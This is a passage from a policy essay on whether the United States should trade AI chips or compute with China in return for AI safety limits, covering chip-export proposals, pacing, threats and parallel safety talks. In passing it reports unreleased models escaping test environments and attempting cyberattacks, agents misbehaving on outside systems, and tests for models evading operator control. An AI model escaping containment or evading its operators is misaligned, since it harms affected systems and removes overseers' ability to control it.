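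It is uncertain how much access to chips would help Chinese developers. But Dario Amodei, who opposes selling them chips, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that whether DeepSeek kept making models near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get. Such dependence would be a reason to withhold chips, but also to expect Chinese labs to accept substantial limits in return for them.

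### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes tying chip exports to safety rules through a Secure Chips Agreement among the countries that make advanced AI chips and the machines and materials behind them. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that complied with the standards of a new International AI Agency. Small purchases and ordinary chips would be exempt. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the covered chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

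To qualify, a country would have to regulate its own frontier developers. Belfield starts from four duties and expects each to become stricter over time:

- Developers tell the government before they start a frontier training run. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, and might have to wait for approval.
- They report how they protect the model's weights from theft.
- Owners of large data centres report them, along with large computing jobs for foreign customers. Auditors would later receive usage reports and inspect the sites.
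- Developers share the results of their safety tests. Later, outsiders would run the tests and a regulator could block a release.

When Belfield wrote, such duties usually started at training runs of 10²⁶ operations, which only a handful of companies could afford. The country would also have to track its advanced chips by giving each one a unique identity and an entry in a registry. Belfield thinks the registry could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

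A country would receive chips only after it complied with the limits, and shipments would continue only while it kept complying. The prospect of losing future shipments would give it a reason to keep following the rules. A country that broke them would keep the chips it had, but those would go out of date within a few years, and its developers would fall behind without the next generation. If it came back into compliance, the members could reconsider whether to supply it again.

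Belfield takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as his model. Under it, members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to a country without safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. He argues that chips are in one way easier to control than uranium. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers watch has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. Those companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

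The nuclear treaty also lets five countries keep their weapons and forbids them to everyone else, and Belfield expects people to criticize his agreement for creating a similar divide. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips, might resent having to qualify. But the comparison is a little unfair, because any country could qualify for chips by regulating its developers, whereas the nuclear treaty sorted countries by whether they had tested a weapon before 1967, which they can't change now.

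Belfield responds to the concern that his agreement would antagonise China. He argues that the existing controls cut off all access to advanced chips, whereas the agreement would at least offer a way to regain it. He adds that the controls will continue anyway because both American parties support them so strongly. This was a good answer in 2024, but Chinese firms can now buy H200s, and the agreement would add a condition to those purchases where none exists. It would still improve on the present rules for Blackwell chips.

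Belfield does not expect China to join soon. He thinks the agency will probably consist of American allies, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger over the chip controls and Western fear of Chinese spies. He also proposes that America and its allies build frontier AI in a joint project, and writes that both this project and the chips agreement would "continue and deepen" China's exclusion from the cutting edge. A Chinese official who read the paper might reasonably doubt that the offer of chips was meant for China.

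Even if Beijing took the offer at face value, it would be submitting to the judgement of its rivals. Under Belfield's scheme, the United States and its allies would be the ones withholding chips, whereas developing countries hold half the seats on the Multilateral Fund's committee.

Washington would have work to do as well. Belfield assumed that it would build on President Biden's executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Trump administration now has what the Center for American Progress calls a secret, de facto licensing system for frontier models. Secret rules might restrain American developers, but Beijing would be unlikely to match them or to believe that they bind anyone.

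Belfield also describes changes to the chips that would allow a more limited offer. Manufacturers could restrict how fast chips exchange data, which would stop a buyer from joining thousands of them into a training cluster. He suggests that members could export such chips to countries that did not qualify for normal ones. A Chinese company could use them to serve its existing models to customers but would struggle to train a bigger model on them. Another design would make each chip depend on a digital certificate that the supplier renews, so chips already delivered would slow down or stop if the buyer broke the rules.

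### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed a similar scheme in *Chips for Peace* (2024), two months before the date on Belfield's paper. It put more emphasis on what members would receive. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology.

Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise get little, and preventing non-members from undercutting them, mainly through controls on chips and cloud computing. The regulation would be narrow. If tests found no dangerous capabilities in a model, each country's own laws would govern it, and many dangerous models could still go on sale with safeguards.

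Benefit-sharing is the side-payment in this scheme. O'Keefe wants it to compensate countries for the burden of the other two commitments. The benefits listed are subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. Countries could choose among these, and recipients would help write the terms from the start.

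O'Keefe mainly has in mind offering benefits to poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. He treats China as a rival donor whose aid comes with fewer conditions, and thinks the United States should outbid it. He later leaves open whether only democracies should be members, and writes that if China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, the scheme would be seriously weakened unless China joined. By then the offer of chips would be worth much less to Beijing, so Washington would do better to make it early.

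National regulators would apply the common standards. An international body's inspectors, other members, and the intelligence services of powerful countries would look for violations. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and models.

O'Keefe also recognizes that a country might take its share of chips or model weights, leave the agreement and keep them. If China received 10,000 H200s in return for accepting a training cap of 10²⁵ operations, a developer could use them to break the cap within a month of delivery. An H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for a large run, 10,000 of them would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

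### Amodei's offer in 2024 and his position now

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity. One passage describes a coalition of democracies that builds a lead in AI, partly by denying its rivals chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the lead to achieve military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace. Eventually, he wrote, even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition in return for those benefits.

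Amodei's proposal is far from a chips-for-limits deal. He wanted the coalition to share what AI produces, but to gain its lead by keeping chips from rivals. Those rivals would have to give up competing with democracies altogether, whereas Belfield would have them regulate their developers. The coalition would also share the benefits only after it had won, when China would have little power left to make it keep its promise.

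Amodei has since taken a harder line on chips. At Davos in January 2026, he said selling them to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, *Anthropic CEO*, 2026). In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described export controls as a way to preserve options, which does not rule out relaxing them later in exchange for something.

By September, Amodei wanted China's cooperation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with serious attention to verification. The steps need not come strictly in this order. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time well.

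In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He believed that these measures, done well, could significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation and propose holding China back in the same essay. His remark appears in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a hostile article in the state-run Global Times.

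Amodei's two aims can be compatible. A bigger lead gives American developers more room to slow down, and Anthropic expects that engaging China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States defends its advantage in compute. China would also give up less by accepting a limit if it had little hope of catching up. But it would have to accept being further behind, and Amodei's terms include no side-payment (p is zero), so the limits on American developers would be its only inducement to agree.

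Amodei has not changed his position on this since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarizes the international part of the plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The November essay calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei said in December he could support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

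### Chips, model access or money

Researchers who study how to share AI's benefits internationally mostly write about poorer countries. Claire Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources such as compute, giving access to finished AI systems, and passing on part of the money AI earns. Countries might share these benefits to support economic development, to help others control their own technology, or to win partners for AI governance, but only the last is much of a reason to pay China.

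Model access is probably the weakest offer. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States support useful AI applications for partner countries so that they feel less need for frontier compute of their own. This could work for a country with no frontier developer, but China has several, and some of them give their models away. American companies would also have to reverse course. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as Chhabra told the Senate. US officials already accuse Chinese labs of distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one, so wider access would help them catch up.

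Money would not directly add to China's compute, although developers could spend it on Huawei chips. The payments would also have to be very large. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a computing cluster for a model of the GPT-6 generation would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The $385 million for which China agreed to end HCFC production would hardly matter to a company making decisions on that scale. A share of American AI revenue would come closer to matching what China gives up, since it would reduce what China would lose by coming second, but it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to it.

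Chips are what Chinese developers can use most directly, which also makes them the riskiest thing to hand over. The main objection to the whole idea is that the United States might lose more from this than it gained. Renting out compute avoids part of the risk. The chips stay in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and the operator can cut off a customer the day it breaks the agreement, whereas chips already handed over would remain useful until they went out of date. Beijing would see this as a drawback, because its developers would be working on machines that someone else could switch off.

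### Smaller requests

Under some proposals from 2026, the United States would ask China for less and offer no chips. The Center for American Progress listed five things for Washington to seek in its September talks with Beijing: an emergency line for AI safety, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a joint statement by the two presidents, and a commitment by both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. Later that month, the two governments agreed on a channel for incidents.

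The commitment on research comes closest to a payment, since China would receive American safety methods. But the think tank says publishing them might be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people everywhere download. That is sensible safety policy, but it makes the research useless for bargaining, because Beijing would get it either way.

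The proposals differ most in what they would give China and when:

| Proposal | Commitment | Benefit | Order | Who acts on a breach | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Regulate frontier developers and track chips | Imports of the best chips | Compliance first, then continuing supply | An agency monitors; exporting countries withhold chips | Could qualify later, but probably outside at first |
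| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, keep dangerous AI from outsiders | Chips and models; for poorer members also compute or cash | Side by side | Inspectors and other members; expulsion possible | Left open |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Support the coalition; rivals stop competing | A share of what AI produces | The coalition wins first | Not specified | Among the last to join |
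| Pacing plan (Amodei) | Coordinate on safety and pace | American limits, but no chips | Democracies can start first | Evaluators check companies; no international judge named | Needed for global pacing |
| September talks (Center for American Progress) | Report urgent dangers, publish safety research | The same from the United States | Both at once | Nobody | A founding party |

Charlie Andrade's student essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) gives a reason to start with small requests. Andrade takes three conditions for economic pressure to work from the political scientist William Norris. The country applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have nowhere else to buy, and the demand must be small enough for the target to agree to. In Andrade's view, American export controls did not meet the last condition because Beijing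 understood them as a demand to accept permanent American dominance in technology.

Andrade does not propose paying China, but the last condition applies to payments too. China is unlikely to promise to stay behind for good, however many chips it is offered, but it might promise to test models. Andrade suggests that before releasing a frontier model, developers in both countries test whether it can improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. The rule would need to cover only about two dozen organisations.

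The two ideas would combine fairly easily. The Commerce Department could license rented compute for Chinese developers three months at a time, renewing each licence only if the developer had put its latest model through the agreed tests. American developers would run the same tests. If a Chinese developer stopped testing, it would lose its rented compute at the end of the quarter, and the United States would have given away at most three months of computing. Beijing would probably want a say in who had failed to comply, as it had on the Multilateral Fund's committee, rather than leave that decision to the Commerce Department.

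## The case for pressure and the case for withholding chips

Washington could also seek an agreement by threatening to cut off chips and compute instead of offering more. But many supporters of tight export controls do not want to trade them for anything. They are easy to confuse with people who see the controls as a bargaining tool, because both groups back much the same rules today. If Beijing offered to accept a cap on training runs that inspectors could check, those who want to bargain would relax the controls in return, while those who think chips are too valuable to trade would welcome the cap and keep the controls.

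### A threat in place of a payment

Throttling means tightening a rival's supply of chips and compute, or threatening to, in order to bring it to an agreement. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed it in October 2026, after unreleased models at American companies escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

Goldstein and Salib assume that China will refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten to cut China's chip supply. They want a mutual deal that would require American developers to slow down too. By agreeing, China would secure limits on American developers and avoid the cut.

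In Barrett's formula, the threat brings back the term for lost trade. China joins if

p + a + t > c − g

where t is now what throttling would cost it. In the earlier example, joining cost China 100, its own restraint gained it 10, and it valued the American limits at 50. A threat to do more than 40 worth of damage could then replace the payment of 40. The threat costs Washington nothing if Beijing gives way, whereas a payment falls due exactly when the deal succeeds. If Beijing refuses, Washington has to carry out the threat and bear the consequences, or back down and find that nobody believes the next one.

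A threat to withhold chips also changes what Beijing can expect if it refuses a deal. Suppose Beijing values drawing level with the United States at 100, staying six months behind at 60 and falling two years behind at 10. If it has an even chance of drawing level or staying six months behind, refusing is worth 80, and it will reject a deal that fixes the gap at six months. Suppose the United States then restricts China's chip supply, so that China either makes up the loss with its own chips and draws level, or falls two years behind. If Beijing puts its chance of success at 30%, refusing is worth 37 and the deal looks attractive. At 60%, refusing is worth 64, and Beijing would rather build its own chips, as it would at any chance above about 56%.

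The threat therefore works only if Beijing doubts its own chipmakers, and it gives Beijing a reason to spend more on them. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the controls that began in October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* adds that Chinese companies learned to get more out of fewer chips. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that China's plan for a domestic supply chain long predates the American restrictions on AI chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted, but it also finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain.

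There are signs that tighter restrictions on compute would hamper Chinese developers. In November, DeepSeek reportedly began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for non-paying users to save computing power (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). Washington might therefore be able to cut off about two fifths of the compute China was expecting. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

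But Washington has already carried out part of the threat. Its November rule on remote access began to cut off rented compute, and it asked China for no limits on AI in return. Washington could still threaten to withdraw H200 licences or restrict more chipmaking equipment, but on rented compute it can now only offer relief from the rule. China's Commerce Ministry says the rule violates the trade truce, so Beijing would see that relief as the return of something it already had.

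A threat also has to come with a believable promise to stop if the other side complies. Goldstein and Salib's bargain fails if Beijing expects Washington to keep tightening after China agrees. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American visitor recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the two superpowers needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who sees arms control that way will suspect that signing a limit under pressure is a step towards defeat.

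American supporters of pressure have the opposite worry, that Beijing would not follow through on a deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* supports talks on AI but rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments as low. If that is right, restricting chips might produce a signed agreement but little change inside the labs.

### Chips as too valuable to trade

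On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell the H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers and would give the US government 25% of the revenue. Critics of that decision make the clearest case for denial, or withholding chips to preserve the American lead no matter what China might offer in return.

Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, made the military argument in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). He wrote that Chinese developers were short of compute and had to split jobs across many weaker chips, which used more energy. The H200 would relieve them of this need, he argued, just as the Chinese military was putting AI into autonomous weapons, including the "robotic wolves" that took part in a landing exercise that October. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy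 Accelerator, another Washington think tank, also thinks the decision to offer China the chips will affect the military balance, and called it "a disaster" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

American chips would help the Chinese military mainly by helping Chinese developers train better models, which the military could then use. The military argument therefore depends on how much more capable those models would become. Burnham's examples are not the best evidence for it, because the robot wolves do not carry data-center chips such as H200s, and anyone can download the DeepSeek models used in military hospitals.

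Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the sales "nuts" and said that America was giving away its advantage. In September 2022 he had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as semiconductors was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (The Wire China, *Walling Off China*, 2025). If that is the aim, Washington never has chips to spare, because any sale makes the lead smaller than it could have been.

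Alan Estevez, who ran the export controls under Biden, rejects the commercial argument for selling chips to China. In Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026), he says American companies can find plenty of customers elsewhere, while selling American technology to China gives it a foundation for its own. He says Chinese chipmaking is a couple of generations behind and credits controls on chipmaking tools. David Feith, who makes a similar case at the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

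Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, although he also talks to Beijing about AI. He has acted on that view. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, although it is formally a Commerce Department rule. Anthropic estimates that tighter controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

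Some of the criticism of the H200 sales is about what the United States got in return. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Trump won a trade truce in October 2025 without offering chips, then approved the sales six weeks later and apparently got nothing for them. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) likewise complains that the United States received little. A supporter of side-payments can agree with all of this and ask for a better deal. Burnham's fear that the sale would set a bad precedent for future negotiations also fits this view, because Beijing has obtained H200s without promising anything about AI and will expect something better in return for a promise.

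Sullivan and Estevez's argument is harder to answer, because they object to strengthening China's AI at all. But a lead does not limit what Chinese developers do. If Anthropic's figure is right and American labs can build a model in 2028 that helps people make biological weapons, a Chinese lab could build one in 2029 or 2030, test it as little as it likes and publish the weights. *Contain and Verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about racing in general, arguing that China and others can still get there after America does. It proposes that both countries accept limits they can verify and spread defences against dangerous AI.

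Withholding chips could even increase the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may not be racing now but could feel forced to start if the idea of a race takes hold. The strongest case for withholding chips is therefore that it gains time, but someone would still have to make American developers use that time to build defences.

### Whether the United States could slow down without China

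If American developers can slow down on their own and stay ahead, Washington does not have to threaten or pay Beijing to protect its lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that they mostly can. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that labs use for it, while companies continue to deploy the models they have. He assumes that pacing has safety benefits and considers only how much it would harm American security.

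Parrack thinks people should worry about the American lead in compute rather than the lead in research. American developers are a few months ahead in research, but the United States is several years ahead in compute, with about nine times as much for AI as China has.

More compute lets a lab run more experiments at once and use more AI models as researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research speeds up by less than compute grows, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he estimates that the American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed generally grows with the square root of compute, a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast.

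Compute also runs AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military. Call China's total compute 1 and America's 9. If China put half of its compute into research, it would have 0.5 left for everything else. The United States could match that research effort with 0.5 of its own and have 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much. (This treats American research as a single effort. If three competing labs each spent 0.5, the ratio would be 15.)

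Other estimates of the American advantage are lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of a little over six. If the ratio is six instead of nine, Parrack's figure of 17 falls to 11, which is still a large advantage.

He adds that pacing might slow labs down less than it seems to. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. A slower pace might have prevented some of these problems. It would also give labs time to protect their models against spies. Parrack calls the American lead illusory if China can steal the weights or distil the models.

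This last point matters for his estimate of research speed. If the leading American lab worked nearly twice as fast as its Chinese rival, and neither learned from the other, the gap between them should be widening quickly. Yet the best Chinese models are still only months behind. Copying is probably part of the reason, and if so, slower progress at the leading American labs would slow Chinese developers too.

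Parrack's figures also allow a rough estimate of how far an American lab could slow down alone. If a Chinese lab has 1 unit of compute and spends half on research, an American lab with 3.5 units could match that effort with 0.5 units, or about 14% of its compute, and use the rest for safety work and customers. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outsiders and at least 25% on transparent safety work. That would leave the American lab at most 5% for other research, or 0.175 units, about a third of what the Chinese lab spends. By the square-root rule, the American lab would then do research at about 60% of the Chinese lab's speed and would eventually lose its lead.

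So American developers could probably accept a moderate limit without China, but a strict one would need Chinese limits as well. Tests before release are cheaper still. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which starts from a tenfold American compute advantage, estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, also thinks that people who expect American pacing to let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. (The missile gap was a Soviet lead in missiles that American politicians feared around 1960 and that turned out not to exist.)

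One of the three ways Parrack thinks his argument might fail is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. This is a serious possibility, since four Chinese labs of the size he assumes would together have more compute than the leading American lab. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, predicts that a Chinese planner will do this, with clusters of more than 100,000 chips that bring at least one lab close to American levels. American companies could pool their compute in response, but they would have to stop competing first.

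Export controls might also fail while America slows down. SemiAnalysis has counted enough restricted Nvidia chips in China to draw about as much power as a million H200s with their servers and cooling (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). Parrack's argument depends on the ninefold advantage lasting. It therefore implies that chips are a risky payment, because Washington would be giving away some of the advantage that lets American developers slow down.

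Finally, the United States might misjudge the gap and fall behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues formally that a leader loses its lead if it advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, unless the leader finishes first, and that even a slowdown that preserves the lead leaves less time to catch up later. The paper concludes that restraint benefits both countries if both practise it, but that an agreement lasts only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

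Moderate pacing by America alone would raise the price of a deal. American limits helped to persuade China to join because it could get them only through a deal. If American developers slow down regardless, China benefits without joining, and the payment in the earlier example rises from 40 back to 90. Washington could keep some bargaining power by accepting a moderate limit now and a stricter one only if China reciprocates. It would still need a deal to make Chinese models safer, though no longer to protect its lead.

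### What Rhodium expects from trade and from enforcement

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, estimated in December 2026 how much American policy could change the compute gap. Rhodium compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent abroad.

In its transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the big American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and then narrows. In the enforcement scenario, the United States stops most smuggling and unauthorised remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the gap in 2027 from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. After that, the result depends on how fast Chinese factories increase their output:

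| Gap in 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

These figures show roughly how large the threat and the reward are. Assuming American compute is about the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms would have 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 under the transactional approach as under strict enforcement if Chinese factories disappoint, and about 1.7 times as much if they do well. Beijing would give up a good deal for American compute in the first case and much less in the second, but it has to decide before it knows how well the factories will do. Its leaders have also spent years telling Chinese companies to prepare to do without American chips.

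Both scenarios require the United States to stop chip smuggling and unregulated rentals. Otherwise Chinese firms can get compute without accepting any conditions, so supporters of side-payments have as much reason to want good enforcement as Sullivan or Bessent does.

Rhodium expects neither scenario to fully happen. Fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology executives in the White House will probably keep Washington on what it calls a "muddled path". In November, for example, the administration issued its strictest chip rule, and Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China who had just resigned as chief executive. Meanwhile, Beijing keeps working on self-reliance. A muddled policy is a poor basis for either kind of bargain, because Beijing can't trust a threat to cut off chips or a promise to keep supplying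 them.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a middle course in which Washington would peg the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, keeping the American compute advantage at a fixed, favourable level instead of maximising it. American companies would earn money in China without the gap closing. But a fixed American advantage is very close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to refuse, so China might buy the chips and still reject limits on its developers.

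### China's power to retaliate

China can also withhold materials. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment, and about 80% of the world's natural graphite. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new American chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025, after the October truce. By then its export controls had helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war. CSIS thinks China eased its controls on rare earths, which are used in strong magnets, in exchange for relief from American export controls.

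The experience changed American policy, and Beijing learned from it that threats work on Washington. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that the rare earth controls "spooked" the administration into a technological détente. He fears that the administration will give up a long-term advantage for short-term calm.

China's reaction to the November rule was milder. The Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban, days before the suspension was due to lapse. This gives some support to the case for throttling, since the United States had just made its largest move on chips in years and still received gallium. But there are other possible explanations for China's restraint. Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington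 enforces the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move goes further.

The extension expires on 10 January 2027, along with the rest of the truce. If Trump threatened to restrict China's chip supply when he meets Xi in Miami in mid-December, Beijing could respond within a month by letting the suspension lapse. Its threat would also work faster, because a car factory that runs out of magnets has to stop within weeks, while a Chinese lab that can't buy new chips can keep training on its old ones for years.

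## The case for keeping safety apart from trade, and the view from China

Several Americans who want to talk to China about AI safety oppose linkage, which means making safety measures depend on trade concessions. One reason is that a safety agreement that depended on chips might not survive a trade dispute in which Washington cut China's chip supply and Beijing responded by withholding gallium.

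### Parallel action

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes an alternative he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would adopt safeguards because it thinks its own security requires them, whatever the other does. The two governments would then tell each other about new threats and ways to detect and control dangerous capabilities. Sheehan thinks a binding, enforceable agreement is probably not possible right now, and would treat one as a bonus.

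For example, an American lab might work out how to test whether a model is trying to evade its operators' control. American officials could describe the test to their Chinese counterparts, and a developer in Hangzhou might start using it because it doesn't want to lose control of its models either. Some safety techniques would also help a developer build a more capable model. Sheehan would share those that mostly improve safety. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

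Chinese officials would also have something to teach. China has spent four years building a system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models, and Sheehan thinks this has not dramatically slowed innovation.

The talks would also let each government see how much the other understands. Without any information, leaders in both countries will assume the other side is ignoring safety to win, and will hurry. Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe whatever they hear. But if a Chinese official says that China tests for some risk, a technical conversation often makes clear whether anyone there has thought hard about it, even though it can't show whether they will act.

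In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution article, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) apply Sheehan's idea to the official dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in May. They would limit the dialogue to technical problems such as cyberattacks, AI help with building weapons, and faulty AI advice that could damage power grids or water systems. They take parallel action to mean that neither country would test its models, or restrain their development, only because the other does. Their example is the 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted this, and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it.

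They also want export controls left out, and specifically reject giving China more powerful chips in return for restrictions on its open models. But in exchange, they ask Washington not to use safety talks as another way of holding back Chinese AI.

Julian Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) made a similar case in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, a week before the September summit. They wrote that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about.

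Talks could still seek limits on AI without including chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the dialogue to work towards constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, while leaving export controls alone. That would be a treaty without a side-payment, and MacCarthy and Schonander think it asks for too much too soon.

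### Why its supporters would not pay

Before the September talks, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips." She wants to keep safety separate from the economic contest, so that nobody trades tariff truces or access to chips for promises about dangers that cross borders.

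Trade has already interfered with AI talks between the two governments. When they met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion veered into politics and trade. Official talks on AI safety then stopped for two years.

A formal link would make this worse. Suppose Washington renewed licences for rented compute only while Chinese developers tested their models. If the trade truce lapsed in January and Washington froze the licences in a dispute over rare earths, the developers would lose their reason to test, even though their models would be just as dangerous as before.

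Keeping safety and trade apart would not fully protect the talks, though. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Nobody had linked either set of talks to trade. With parallel action, a similar break would interrupt only the exchange of information, because each country would still have its own reasons to keep its safeguards.

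Linkage also invites each side to charge for what it would do anyway. Economists know this problem from carbon offsets, where they call it additionality. If Washington pays p for a safeguard, and there is a probability q that China would have adopted it without payment, the expected price of the safety it really gains is

p / (1 − q)

If China would never have acted alone, the real price of a payment of 20 is 20. If there was a 75% chance that it would have, the real price is 80, because only one such payment in four would change what China does. The chance that China would act alone is probably close to zero for a cap on training compute. It may be high for tests before release, because Chinese regulators already require some.

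Beijing knows its own plans better than Washington does, so it can always claim that a rule it was about to pass anyway is a concession. Worse, it may delay the rule until somebody pays for it. Owners of refrigerant plants had a similar incentive to produce extra HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, when they could sell credits for burning it. Americans could do the same by holding back safety research they would otherwise have published.

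China brought forward some of its cuts under the ozone treaty because it feared that donors would lose interest, which gives some reason to worry less about delay. An offer with a closing date might therefore lead Beijing to act sooner. But it would be much harder to agree on what DeepSeek would have tested without an offer of chips than on what a refrigerator factory would have done without the Fund's money.

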